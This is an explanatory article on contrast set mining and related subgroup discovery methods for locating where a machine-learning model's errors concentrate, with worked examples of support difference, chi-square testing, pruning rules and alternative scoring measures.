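# Contrast set mining for finding where a model fails, with and without discretising continuous features

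## What a contrast set is, and how it can describe a model's errors

Contrast set mining is a method for finding combinations of conditions that are much more common in one group of cases than in another. Stephen Bay and Michael Pazzani, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, introduced it in 1999 to answer questions such as how people with doctorates differ from people with bachelor's degrees. If the two groups are the inputs that a machine-learning model got wrong and the inputs it got right, the results describe where the model's errors concentrate, in terms of properties such as the topic of a question or the length of a text.

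### What an average error rate leaves out

The result of an evaluation is usually one number, the share of test inputs that the model got wrong. That number can be far from the error rate on a particular kind of input. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, 160 questions that each asked for a code in a packet of linked tables. The model answered 102 correctly, an error rate of 36%. The rate was 65% on questions that took three table lookups to get from a project to its code and 7.5% on those that took one. These figures imply 80 questions of each kind, with 52 errors on the three-lookup questions and 6 on the one-lookup questions. Repantis and colleagues deliberately built this difficulty into the questions, so the example shows how large a gap an average can hide but doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

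In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) found an accuracy gap that nobody had planted in a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model's accuracy over 22,281 test images was 0.87. When they split the images by recorded attributes such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. An automatic grouping found a set of images with an accuracy of only 0.61, on which the model almost always diagnosed an enlarged heart. Errors can be concentrated even when average accuracy is very high. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) describes two systems for inflecting Japanese verbs that were both about 98% accurate, and whose remaining errors clustered in a few rare classes.

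In *Characterizing Model Errors and Differences*, Bay and Pazzani (2000) objected that a single number reveals little beyond gross performance and can't tell a designer "On which types of examples is my classifier most and least accurate?" They suggested that a designer who knew the answer could send inputs from a weak area to a human, collect more training data there, or build a separate model for it. A weak area defined by age and education together might also show that the two interact in a way the model's assumptions rule out.

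We can compute a model's error rate on any group of inputs we think of, but *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes in its account of earlier work that the relevant groups are often hard to know in advance. Contrast set mining searches for these groups instead of relying on guesses.

### The terms, on an example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 20%. Each question comes with a text, and input lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 100 thousand tokens (word fragments). The model makes 120 errors on the 200 questions with inputs above 40 thousand and up to 60 thousand tokens (60%), and 80 errors on the other 800 (10%). The error rate does not vary with length within either group, so it does not equal the average of 20% at any length.

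A *case* is a question together with the model's scored answer. A *feature* is a measured property of a case. It is categorical if it takes one of a limited set of named values, as topic does, and continuous if it can take any value in a range, as length does. Length in tokens is always a whole number, but it has so many possible values that it can be treated as continuous in practice. A *condition* is a test on one feature, such as "topic is law" or "length is above 40 and at most 60". Conditions joined by "and" form a conjunction, and a single condition counts as a conjunction of one. All the cases that satisfy a conjunction form a *subgroup*, also called a *slice* in model debugging tools.

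*Groups* are the non-overlapping sets that the analyst wants to compare, here the 200 failures and the 800 successes. A subgroup normally contains cases from both.

| | Length above 40 and at most 60 | Any other length | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Successes | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All cases | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The *support* of a conjunction X in a group G is the share of that group's cases that satisfy it:

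support(X, G) = (cases in G that satisfy X) / (all cases in G)

For "length is above 40 and at most 60", support among failures is 120 of 200, or 60%. Among successes it is 80 of 800, or 10%. The *support difference* is 50 percentage points.

These two percentages equal the two error rates only because the subgroup and the group of failures both contain 200 cases. The subgroup's error rate is its number of errors divided by its size, while its support among the failures is the same number divided by the total number of errors. In the table-lookup test of Repantis and colleagues, long chains account for 52 of the 58 failures (90%) and 28 of the 102 successes (27%), while the error rates are 65% for long chains and 7.5% for the rest.

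A *contrast set* is a conjunction whose support differs meaningfully between groups. Bay and Pazzani give "meaningfully" two parts:

P(X | G₁) ≠ P(X | G₂)

|support(X, G₁) − support(X, G₂)| ≥ δ

The difference in probabilities must pass a statistical test, which guards against differences due to sampling chance. The analyst also sets a threshold δ, the minimum difference in support, to exclude differences too small to matter. Bay and Pazzani set δ at 2 percentage points in their study of model errors.

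A contrast set can also be more common among successes than among failures. In the example, "length is at most 40" holds for 40 of the 200 failures (20%) and 360 of the 800 successes (45%), so it describes an area where the model is more reliable than average. An analyst looking for weaknesses keeps the contrast sets that are more common among failures, hoping to find a *failure region*, a subgroup in which the model's true error rate is higher than elsewhere. The true error rate is the rate over an unlimited supply of similar inputs, so a contrast set found in 1,000 cases is evidence of a failure region but may still be a product of chance.

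### From census data to model errors

The method was first used to compare groups in data, not to study models. *Detecting Change in Categorical Data*, a set of slides by Dwyer (2007) on Bay and Pazzani's 1999 paper of the same name, repeats the paper's finding from United States census data that 2.7% of people with a doctorate worked in sales, against 15.8% of people with a bachelor's degree. "Occupation is sales" is therefore a contrast set with a support difference of 13.1 percentage points. A longer journal article followed in 2001, which later authors usually cite for the definition.

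The 2000 paper extended contrast set mining to model errors with a simple procedure. One runs the trained model on held-out test data, adds a column that records whether each prediction was right, and mines for contrast sets with that column as the group. The same procedure compares two models if the column records whether their predictions agree.

Bay and Pazzani tried this on a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a sequence of tests. The tree predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right for 13,811 people and wrong for 2,470. One of the contrast sets was "married". The tree's accuracy on married people was 13 percentage points below its average, so it made 925 more errors on them than it would have at its average rate. For people who had never married and earned at most $50,000, accuracy was 15 points above average, close to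 perfect.

Among single conditions, "salary is above $50,000" had the largest effect, with accuracy 26 points below average and 1,013 additional errors. The designer can learn from this condition that the tree misses high earners, but can't use it to pick out risky inputs in advance, because salary is what the tree predicts. The features included in the search determine whether a contrast set can flag likely errors in advance or only describe them afterwards.

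A designer might instead train an ordinary classifier to predict the model's mistakes and read off its rules. Bay and Pazzani tested this with a standard rule learner called C5, which missed both "married" and "salary is above $50,000". A rule learner like C5 keeps dividing the data to find small, nearly pure sets, and once a rule covers some cases, it does not search for other ways to describe them. The median C5 rule accounted for a change of 44 errors, compared with 148 for the median contrast set. The contrast sets were also more stable. Between random samples of 5,000 test cases, the overlap of the rule sets (rules in common, divided by all rules in either set) averaged 0.54 for contrast sets and 0.25 for C5. Even 0.54 is modest, and both figures are inflated because the samples were drawn from the same 16,281 people and so shared many of them.

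### Related methods, and an unrelated one

Several research communities arrived at nearly the same task and gave it different names. In *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery*, Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb (2009) matched the terms used by three of these communities and showed that each one's task can be translated into the others'.

*Efficient Mining of Emerging Patterns* (Dong and Li, 1999), presented at the same conference as Bay and Pazzani's work on contrast sets, describes *emerging patterns*, which are conjunctions whose support rises sharply from one data set to another. Dong and Li measure this rise by the growth rate, which is the ratio of the two supports, whereas contrast set mining uses their difference. In the 1,000-question example, the growth rate is 60% / 10% = 6. As Kralj Novak and colleagues point out, a pattern with supports of 10% and 1% ranks above one with supports of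 70% and 10% on growth rate. The order reverses on support difference, which is 9 points for the first pattern and 60 for the second. If the groups are failures and successes, the growth rate can therefore favour a pattern that covers a tenth of the errors over one that covers most of them.

*Subgroup discovery*, which Willi Klösgen and Stefan Wrobel defined in 1996 and 1997, starts from a population and a property of interest. It looks for subgroups that are as large as possible and in which the property is unusually frequent or rare. A common score for this is weighted relative accuracy, the subgroup's share of all cases multiplied by the amount by which the property is more frequent there than overall. With "the model failed" as the property, the example gives 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.08. Kralj Novak and colleagues set out a derivation by the computer scientist Peter Flach that ties this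 score to the support difference:

weighted relative accuracy = P(G₁) × P(G₂) × [support(X, G₁) − support(X, G₂)]

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, which is again 0.08. The shares of failures and successes are constant within a data set, so the two scores rank all candidate subgroups in the same order.

*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) looks for subgroups within which two populations differ. One example is a subgroup of COVID-19 patients whose overall mortality was not high, but in which men died much more often than women. The paper applies the same search to model errors. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (2025) looks for subgroups in which a model's predictions are unusually certain or uncertain.

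*Slice finding* is the machine-learning community's name for automatically searching for groups of data on which a model underperforms. *BehaviorBox* credits the task to Chung and colleagues, whose system Slice Finder, described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), searches a validation data set for problematic slices and displays them to the user. Early slice finders relied on recorded features, as contrast set mining does. Several later ones cluster inputs that look similar in a neural network's internal representation, which Bissoto and colleagues confusingly call "subgroup discovery". This clustering can find a weak spot that no recorded feature captures, but the clusters come without descriptions, and Bissoto and colleagues could explain several of their 15 clusters only in part or not at all. A contrast set is itself a description, but it can't include anything that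 nobody measured.

In the evaluation of language models, "contrast set" more often means a set of new test inputs written by an expert, whereas a mined contrast set is a statement about cases that already exist. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed the expert-written kind in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. The makers of a test edit some of its inputs by hand, in small ways that typically change the right answer. One example pairs a photograph with the statement that two similar chow dogs are face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the statement false. Comparing a model's answers on the original and edited inputs shows whether it responds to the detail that decides the answer. On ten datasets, models did up to 25% worse on the edited inputs than on the original tests.

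### Where continuous features cause trouble

Support is the number of cases that satisfy a condition, so we need conditions before we can count. A categorical feature gives us one condition for each value, so if topic can be law, medicine or history, there are three conditions to try. Exact values don't work as conditions on length, because "length is exactly 41,300 tokens" holds for at most one question in the example, and we can't learn anything about the model from one case. Useful conditions on length are intervals, which need *cut points*, the values where they begin and end.

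The example supplied the cut points 40 and 60. An analyst who has only the 1,000 scored answers must find cut points, and if all lengths are different, there are 500,500 ways to select an unbroken run of questions by length. Contrast set research long neglected this problem. According to Kralj Novak and colleagues, it dealt mainly with categorical data, while subgroup discovery also handled numeric features. For the census data, Bay and Pazzani looked at histograms and chose cut points that seemed meaningful to them. Repantis and colleagues, in their audits of public benchmarks, cut every numeric feature at its median. Neither method used the errors to choose cut points, so the resulting intervals would not necessarily match the ranges where the model fails.

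## How the standard algorithm searches and tests

Bay and Pazzani named their algorithm STUCCO, short for Search and Testing for Understandable Consistent Contrasts. Azevedo, in *Rules for Contrast Sets*, calls it the standard approach to contrast set mining. STUCCO looks for every conjunction that qualifies as a contrast set. A conjunction either leaves a feature out or fixes it at one of its values, so ten features with four values each allow 5¹⁰ − 1 = 9,765,624 conjunctions. The algorithm therefore has to skip most of them without missing contrast sets, and account for the false positives that so many tests produce.

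### The search tree

STUCCO arranges the conjunctions in a tree. The root is the empty conjunction, which every case satisfies, and the levels below it contain single conditions, then pairs, then triples. The algorithm puts the conditions in an order and extends a conjunction only with conditions that come later in that order, so it reaches each conjunction by only one route. For example, if the order is "topic is law", "length is above 40 and at most 60" and "question includes a table", the pair of law and table appears only below "topic is law".

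The search finishes one level of the tree before it starts the next. At each level it takes four steps:

1. Go through the data and count how many cases in each group satisfy each candidate.
2. Check each candidate against the two requirements for a contrast set.
3. Drop the candidates that can't have any qualifying extensions.
4. Extend the others by one condition to form the candidates for the next level.

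A candidate that fails the check in step 2 can still survive step 3, because the result for a short conjunction does not reliably predict the results for longer ones built from it. In a mushroom data set that Azevedo analysed, white caps were more common among edible mushrooms (17.1%) than among poisonous ones (8.2%), yet all 112 white-capped mushrooms from urban habitats were poisonous. A model can likewise be reliable on a broad kind of input but fail on a narrow part of it.

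The search goes level by level, so it finds the simplest descriptions first, but it needs a lot of memory. On census records from the Los Angeles area, STUCCO ran out of memory when Azevedo allowed conjunctions of more than five conditions.

### The two requirements

To be a contrast set, a conjunction X must show a statistically significant difference between groups and a support difference of at least δ. If there are more than two groups, each requirement only has to hold for one pair.

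STUCCO checks the first requirement with a chi-square test. The test starts from the assumption that X is equally common in every group, and compares the count O in each cell of the table with the count E that this assumption predicts:

E = (row total × column total) / (all cases)

χ² = sum over all cells of (O − E)² / E

In the 1,000-question example, the model fails on 200 questions in all, and 200 questions are more than 40,000 and at most 60,000 tokens long. If length made no difference, we would expect 200 × 200 / 1,000 = 40 failures in this range, but there are 120.

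| | Observed | Expected | (O − E)² / E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the length range | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Successes in the length range | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| Failures at other lengths | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| Successes at other lengths | 720 | 640 | 10 |

The statistic is the sum of the last column, 250. For a two-by-two table, chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of at least 250 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶. The support difference of 50 percentage points is also far above any reasonable δ, so the condition qualifies. This calculation assumes the range from 40 to 60 was chosen in advance, and an analyst who tried many ranges and kept the best would need a stricter test.

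The census comparison of people with doctorates and people with bachelor's degrees shows why the second requirement is necessary. The data set had 48,842 records, and δ was 1 percentage point. Dwyer reports that "occupation is sales" (2.7% against 15.8%) had a chi-square of 74.9 and a p-value of 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. "Native country is India" also passed both requirements, with a p-value of about 1 in 10,000, although its supports were only 1.6% and 0.5%. In a large data set, even a difference of about one point can be statistically significant. The δ of 2 points that Bay and Pazzani used for model errors would have excluded the India result.

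### Branches that the search can skip

STUCCO uses three rules to drop a conjunction together with everything below it in the tree. All three work because adding a condition cannot enlarge a subgroup.

The minimum deviation size rule drops a conjunction whose support is below δ in every group. Adding conditions can't raise support, and the difference between two supports can't exceed the larger one, so no extension can reach a difference of δ. In the example, where δ is 2 percentage points, this removes any conjunction that holds for fewer than 4 of the 200 failures and fewer than 16 of the 800 successes.

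This rule is safe. *Data Mining Using Contrast-sets* (Satsangi, 2011) describes it as using the support difference, which would make it unsafe because adding a condition can increase that difference. For example, "question includes a table" might hold for half of the failures and half of the successes, a difference of zero, while "question includes a table and topic is law" holds for 40% of the failures and 5% of the successes, a difference of 35 percentage points.

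STUCCO has a rule on expected counts because the chi-square test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when they are small. A common minimum is 5. Adding conditions to a conjunction cannot raise the expected counts of cases that satisfy it, so STUCCO drops the conjunction once one of these counts is too small. The longer conjunctions that extend it could not have a valid chi-square test either, but some could still be real contrast sets. In the example, the expected number of failures in a subgroup is a fifth of its size, so the rule removes every subgroup of fewer than 25 cases. If the model failed on all 20 cases of some kind, STUCCO would not report it, even though the probability of this happening by chance would be less than one in 100 trillion.

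The problem is worse for accurate models. With 20 failures in 1,000 cases, a subgroup needs 250 cases before its expected number of failures reaches 5. Azevedo ran into the same limit on two small data sets, where STUCCO found nothing because some groups had too few members for the test.

The third rule uses the highest chi-square any extension could have. Suppose a conjunction holds for 5 failures and 60 successes. The most extreme extensions keep all the cases from one group and none from the other. Keeping only the 5 failures gives a chi-square of 20.1, and keeping only the 60 successes gives 16.0. No extension can exceed 20.1, which corresponds to a p-value of about 7 in a million. If the search requires a p-value below 1 in a million at this depth, it can drop the whole branch. This is safe as long as the p-value threshold never rises further down the tree.

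STUCCO also discards extensions that seem redundant. If an extra condition leaves the support unchanged in every group, the longer conjunction describes the same cases as the shorter one, so discarding it loses nothing. STUCCO also discards extensions when the gap in support between the groups seems to stay the same whatever conditions it adds. This second rule is a heuristic, because a later condition could still change the gap.

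### Allowing for the number of tests

At a significance level of 5%, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false contrast sets even if the groups did not differ at all. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total risk that the analyst accepts, α, by the number of tests. STUCCO can't do this directly, because at the first level it doesn't yet know how many tests will follow. It assigns half of α to the first level, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, and divides each level's share among the candidates there:

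αₗ = min( α / (2ˡ × |Cₗ|), αₗ₋₁ )

Here |Cₗ| is the number of candidates at level l. Taking the minimum ensures that the significance level never rises with depth, as the chi-square bound requires. If α is 0.05 and there are 20 single conditions, each needs a p-value below 0.05 / (2 × 20) = 0.00125. If 150 pairs remain at the second level, each needs a p-value below 0.05 / (4 × 150), or about 0.00008.

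The significance levels can become extremely strict. On the Los Angeles census records, Azevedo reports a level of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ for single conditions and 8.8 × 10⁻¹¹ for conjunctions of five. With α at 0.05, these figures imply 421 candidate single conditions and about 17.7 million candidate conjunctions of five.

Azevedo nevertheless considers the correction too lenient, because |Cₗ| counts only the candidates that survived pruning. The search selected these partly by how the groups differ, so they are the most likely to pass the test by chance, and the total risk can exceed α. Testing only the largest of 100 observed differences and correcting for a single test is a cruder form of the same mistake. Dropping conjunctions that cover too few cases overall doesn't cause this problem, because a subgroup's size doesn't depend on which of its cases are failures.

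### The filter for surprising results

STUCCO presents the single conditions first. It adds a longer conjunction only if its support differs enough from the support expected from the shorter ones. In the census data, 81% of people with doctorates were men and 14% were managers. If sex and occupation were independent, 11.3% (0.81 × 0.14) would be male managers. The actual figure was 10.9%, which is close enough that STUCCO leaves the conjunction out. For longer conjunctions, it predicts support with a log-linear model, which estimates how often a combination occurs from the frequencies of its parts.

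One conjunction that passed the filter was "sex is male and salary is above $50,000". It held for 61.8% of people with doctorates and 34.8% of people with bachelor's degrees, whereas the single conditions predicted 58.8% and 28.5%. *Discovering and Describing Category Differences* (Bay and Pazzani, 2000) reports that the filter can shrink the output more than tenfold.

The filter doesn't always remove trivial results. When Azevedo ran STUCCO on similar census data, the output included "relationship is husband and sex is male", which had the same support in each group as "relationship is husband" alone. About 64% of the people with doctorates were husbands. If 81% were men and the two conditions were independent, only 52% would be male husbands. The actual figure of 64% therefore looks surprising, even though it only reflects that husbands are men. STUCCO's rule against extensions with unchanged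 support should have removed this result.

For model errors, a more serious problem is that the filter can hide the worst subgroups. Suppose a second condition in the 1,000-question example also holds for 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes, and is independent of length within each group. Both conditions together then hold for 36% of the failures (72 cases) and 1% of the successes (8 cases). The model fails on 72 of these 80 cases, an error rate of 90%, compared with 60% for either condition alone. But 36% and 1% are exactly the percentages expected from the single conditions, so STUCCO would filter out the conjunction. An analyst looking for the least reliable subgroups should therefore also check the unfiltered results.

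### Whether the task needs its own algorithm

Bay and Pazzani developed STUCCO because they thought existing rule finders were unsuitable. An association rule learner finds rules of the form "if A, then B" that hold often enough in the data. According to Dwyer, one such learner produced 26,796 rules for people with bachelor's degrees and 1,674 for people with doctorates. At least 25,122 of the rules for the first group had no counterpart in the second, which makes the groups hard to compare. The output also didn't show which differences were statistically significant.

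Webb, Butler and Newlands (2003) were surprised to find that Magnum Opus, a commercial rule finder, could mine contrast sets. They compared a department store's sales on two days, and allowed only rules whose conclusion was one of the two days. According to Satsangi, Magnum Opus found 83 rules, which covered all 19 of STUCCO's contrast sets. Experts considered many more of its results surprising than STUCCO's, but some were probably spurious, because Magnum Opus did not correct for the number of tests. Webb and colleagues also proved that contrast set mining is a special case of rule discovery. Kralj Novak and colleagues, who include Webb, attribute the differences between the two programs' results mainly to their statistical tests.

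Azevedo, Hilderman and Peckham (2007) objected in *Statistical Methodologies for Mining Potentially Interesting Contrast Sets* that rule finders compare frequencies within a group and not between groups. In the 1,000-question example, a rule finder compares the failure rate in the subgroup with the overall failure rate, 60% against 20%. STUCCO compares the share of failures that meet the condition with the share of successes that meet it, 60% against 10%.

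With two groups, comparing one group with the other shows a difference exactly when comparing it with all cases does. If a subgroup contains 20% of all cases but 60% of the failures, it must contain less than 20% of the successes. Bay and Pazzani had already pointed out this equivalence in their study of model errors. The objection matters when there are three or more groups, because a condition can then be more common in one group than overall but still less common there than in another group.

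Satsangi disagreed with Bay and Pazzani about the direction of the rules, and argued that rules from a group to a conjunction can't produce contrast sets with more than one condition. Jabbar and Zaïane repeat this as an empirical finding. The claim is hard to reconcile with the census results, where "sex is male and salary is above $50,000" has two conditions and clearly differs in support between the groups.

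An analyst comparing failures with successes can therefore use an ordinary rule finder. The choice of statistical tests matters more than whether the software is called contrast set mining.

### What CIGAR and Rules for Contrast Sets changed

Hilderman and Peckham's own algorithm, CIGAR (ContrastIng Grouped Association Rules), compares groups two at a time and adds three thresholds to STUCCO's requirements. A conjunction must have a minimum support and a minimum correlation with the group, and a longer conjunction must change that correlation by a minimum amount. The measure of correlation is the phi coefficient. For a table with a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, it is:

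φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

In the example, φ = (120 × 720 − 80 × 80) / 160,000 = 0.5. For a table of this kind, χ² equals the number of cases times φ², which again gives 1,000 × 0.25 = 250. If the data set grows and the proportions stay the same, χ² grows but φ does not, so φ is a measure of effect size.

Hilderman and Peckham suggest a demanding minimum φ of 0.3. When Azevedo added this threshold to another algorithm, as few as three contrast sets remained in the census data. The threshold can also exclude small subgroups. In the 1,000-question example, a subgroup of 20 cases on which the model always fails has a φ of only 0.29. CIGAR doesn't correct for the number of tests, because Hilderman and Peckham were more concerned about missing real contrasts than reporting false ones.

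Azevedo's algorithm, Rules for Contrast Sets, also compares pairs of groups but is much stricter about false positives. It replaces the chi-square test with Fisher's exact test, which adds up the probabilities of all tables with the same totals in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one. This test remains valid for small counts, so a subgroup of 20 failures would not drop out merely because its expected count is low. The significance level for conjunctions of length L is:

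α′_L = α / (L_max × S_L)

S_L is the number of possible rules of that length, including those the search never tests, and L_max is the greatest length the search allows. Counting the untested rules answers the objection that STUCCO counts only the surviving candidates. For conjunctions of five conditions in the Los Angeles data, the significance level was 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 2,000 times stricter than STUCCO's.

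A longer conjunction must also improve significantly on every shorter version of itself in the results, or reverse the direction of the difference. On census data for people with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees, Azevedo's algorithm found 72,400 patterns without this check and 41 with it. The check would keep the subgroup with a 90% error rate that STUCCO's filter hides. Among the 200 cases in the length range, the model fails on 72 of the 80 that meet the second condition and 48 of the other 120, so adding that condition improves significantly on length alone.

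Because Azevedo's algorithm is stricter, it missed some results that STUCCO reported on this data, including "sex is male". The two algorithms had only 23 results in common, all of them single conditions.

Comparing pairs makes the results easier to interpret when there are more than two groups. For example, STUCCO reported that the share of people who worked between 20.6 and 40.2 hours a week differed among those with bachelor's degrees (54%), master's degrees (50%) and doctorates (39%). Magalhães and Azevedo, in *Mining Discrimination Patterns along Temporal Databases*, criticise such results for not showing which groups differ. In this case, the pairwise tests found a significant difference only between bachelor's degrees and doctorates. Comparing pairs doesn't have this advantage when the method describes model errors, because failures and successes form a single pair.

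### How a decision tree differs

A decision tree trained to separate failures from successes also produces conjunctions, one for each path from its root to a leaf. The training algorithm chooses the split that best separates the two groups, divides the cases accordingly, and repeats this within each part. This search is greedy, so it never revisits an earlier split. Every case ends up in exactly one leaf, whereas STUCCO's contrast sets can overlap and can leave some cases out.

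Kralj Novak and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented survey of 14 people, 5 of whom disapproved of a proposal. Their decision tree split first on marital status and used sex only to divide the single people, so it had a path for single men but none for men in general. All three single men disapproved. But men in general were also more common among those who disapproved (four of five) than among those who approved (three of nine). A search that judges each conjunction separately can report both the pattern for single men and the one for all men.

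Bay and Pazzani compared STUCCO with the rule learner C5 on data about 13,344 students offered a place at their university, of whom 3,871 enrolled. C5 looks for conditions that predict well whether a student will enrol. For example, 98% of students with a grade average above 4 who lived more than 100 miles away turned the offer down. STUCCO also finds differences that are poor predictors of an individual student's choice; native English speakers made up 39.8% of those who enrolled and 47.9% of those who did not.

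C5 produced 194 rules, with a median effect of only 5 students compared with what the average enrolment rate would predict. STUCCO produced 78 contrast sets, with a median effect of 132 students. Four staff members involved in admissions then rated the 30 results with the largest effects from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. Three preferred STUCCO's set overall and one had no preference. Two gave significantly higher scores to STUCCO's individual results, while the other two raters' scores did not differ significantly between the methods. With only four raters, this is weak evidence that people find contrast sets more useful.

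C5 did particularly badly when the groups were hard to tell apart. In their study of model errors, Bay and Pazzani also looked for cases on which two very similar classifiers disagreed. C5 returned 685 rules with a median effect of two cases, while STUCCO returned 123 contrast sets with a median effect of 64. But a decision tree has an advantage with continuous features, because it can choose a new threshold at every split from the cases that have reached it, whereas STUCCO needs its intervals before the search begins.

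## What counts as a concentration of errors

Contrast set mining measures how common a condition is among the failures, but an evaluator usually wants to know how often the model fails when the condition holds. In the 1,000-question example, "length is at most 40" holds for 20% of the failures, but the model fails on only 10% of the questions that satisfy it.

### From support to error rate

Bayes' rule converts one figure into the other:

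P(failure | X) = support(X, failures) × P(failure) / P(X)

For "length is at most 40", this gives 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.1. Support among the failures can't show a concentration of errors by itself, because a condition that holds for most questions will also hold for most failures. The support difference allows for this by subtracting the support among the successes.

To see what the difference measures, take the share of all cases that lie in the subgroup and fail, and subtract the share that would do so if the subgroup failed at the overall rate:

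P(X) × [P(failure | X) − P(failure)]

= P(X and failure) − P(failure) × P(X)

= P(X and failure) − P(failure) × [P(X and failure) + P(X and success)]

= P(success) × P(X and failure) − P(failure) × P(X and success)

= P(failure) × P(success) × [support(X, failures) − support(X, successes)]

The third line splits the subgroup into its failures and its successes. The fourth uses 1 − P(failure) = P(success). The last replaces P(X and failure) with P(failure) × support(X, failures), and does the same for the successes.

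The expression at the top is weighted relative accuracy, which is 0.08 for the length range from 40 to 60. The derivation shows why it ranks subgroups in the same order as the signed support difference.

Multiplying 0.08 by the 1,000 cases gives 80 extra errors. The model makes 120 errors in the length range, and would make 40 at its average rate. A threshold on the support difference is therefore a threshold on extra errors. In this example, each percentage point of support difference corresponds to 1.6 extra errors, so a δ of 5 points requires at least 8.

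Repantis and colleagues use another measure, the error rate inside a subgroup minus the error rate outside it. Multiplying this measure by P(X) × P(not X) gives the same result as multiplying the support difference by the shares of failures and successes. In their table-lookup test, half the questions needed a long chain of lookups, and the error rates for the two halves differed by 57.5 points, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.575 = 0.144. The support difference of 62.2 points also gives 0.144 when multiplied by those shares. But P(X) × P(not X) varies between subgroups, so the error-rate difference can rank them differently than the support difference does.

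### Small subgroups with high error rates

Ranking by error rate can reverse the order. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions contain a number and 10 ask for the dose of a drug.

| Subgroup | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Extra errors | Support difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length above 40 and at most 60 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 | 50 points |
| Question contains a number | 500 | 120 | 24% | 20 | 12.5 points |
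| Question asks for a drug dose | 10 | 9 | 90% | 7 | 4.4 points |

The dose questions have by far the highest error rate but the smallest support difference. They account for 9 of the 200 failures (4.5%) and 1 of the 800 successes (0.125%), so a δ of 5 percentage points discards them. The same threshold keeps the questions that contain a number, on which the model is only slightly worse than average. The dose errors are unlikely to be due to chance. If each question had a 20% risk of failure, the probability of nine or more failures in ten would be about 4 in a million.

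The same reversal occurs in the data of Repantis and colleagues. The model's error rate was 65% on questions with a long chain and 72.5% on those that also identified the project indirectly, through a staff badge. The published rates imply that the model made 29 errors on the 40 questions with both features, and that the support difference was 39 points for this combination, compared with 62 for long chains alone.

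Other scores strike a different balance between size and error rate. Atzmueller (2015), in *Subgroup Discovery*, describes a family of them:

score = nᵃ × (error rate in the subgroup − overall error rate), with a between 0 and 1

Here n is the number of cases in the subgroup. Setting a to 1 ranks subgroups in the same order as weighted relative accuracy, and setting it to 0 ranks them by error rate alone. At a = 0.5, the length range scores 5.7, the dose questions score 2.2, and the questions containing a number score 0.9. The score at a = 0.5 is close to the statistic of a binomial test, which explains how the dose questions can be strong evidence of a weakness and still fall below δ.

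Kralj Novak and colleagues show that the growth rate used for emerging patterns ranks subgroups in the same order as the error rate. They compare it with the generalisation quotient, a score from subgroup discovery that divides the failures in a subgroup by its successes plus a constant g. If g is 0, the dose questions score 9 and the length range scores 1.5. Raising g to 10 changes these scores to 0.8 and 1.3, which reverses the order.

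An analyst can avoid choosing one balance by looking for the worst subgroup at each minimum size. Among the three subgroups in the table, the worst is the dose questions if the minimum is 10 cases and the length range if it is 200. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for subgroups with unusual outcome distributions. They proved that if the data divide into regions within which the distribution of outcomes is constant, a best subgroup at any minimum size consists of whole regions plus part of at most one other. Describing such a subgroup may require several conjunctions joined by "or", so a search for single conjunctions can miss it. Across 19 data sets and five minimum sizes, their method ranked first in 78 of 95 comparisons with four existing methods.

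Yang and colleagues also found that multiplying a score by subgroup size doesn't make it reliable. They simulated an unusual subgroup covering 8% of the population and an ordinary one covering 15%. When the sample contained 30 cases from the unusual subgroup, a size-weighted score ranked the ordinary one above it more than 20% of the time.

Whether to discard the dose questions depends on the analyst's aim. They matter little for lowering the overall error rate, because removing their 7 extra errors would only reduce it from 20% to 19.3%, while removing the 80 extra errors in the length range would reduce it to 12%. This assumes that the test contains each kind of question as often as real use does. If the test had included 100 dose questions with the same error rate, their support difference would have been about 31 points.

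Discarding the ten dose questions is a mistake if a wrong dose does much more harm than an ordinary error. The analyst can weight each error by its harm and rank subgroups by how far their total weight exceeds that of the same number of average questions, an approach that Atzmueller mentions. Suppose one wrong dose counts as 20 ordinary errors, and no dose question falls in the length range. The average weight per question is then 0.371. The total for the ten dose questions is 176 more than for ten average questions, while the total for the 200 questions in the length range is only 46 more than for 200 average questions.

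Results from a small sample are uncertain even when the errors are serious. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) ranks hospital patients by how much two models disagree about them and how serious their outcomes are. In data on more than 250,000 admissions, a small subgroup defined by age and a cardiac diagnosis had a high score, but the estimate was too uncertain to make it a high priority. For the ten dose questions, a sensible next step would be to test the model on more questions like them. *Divisi* (2025), which describes an interactive search tool, argues for letting analysts combine several criteria instead of relying on error rate alone.

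### Which groups to compare

Comparing failures with successes shows where the model fails, but it groups all kinds of error together. An analyst may want to know what distinguishes one kind from another, such as invented answers from refusals. Comparing only those two kinds of error, without the successes, can produce misleading results.

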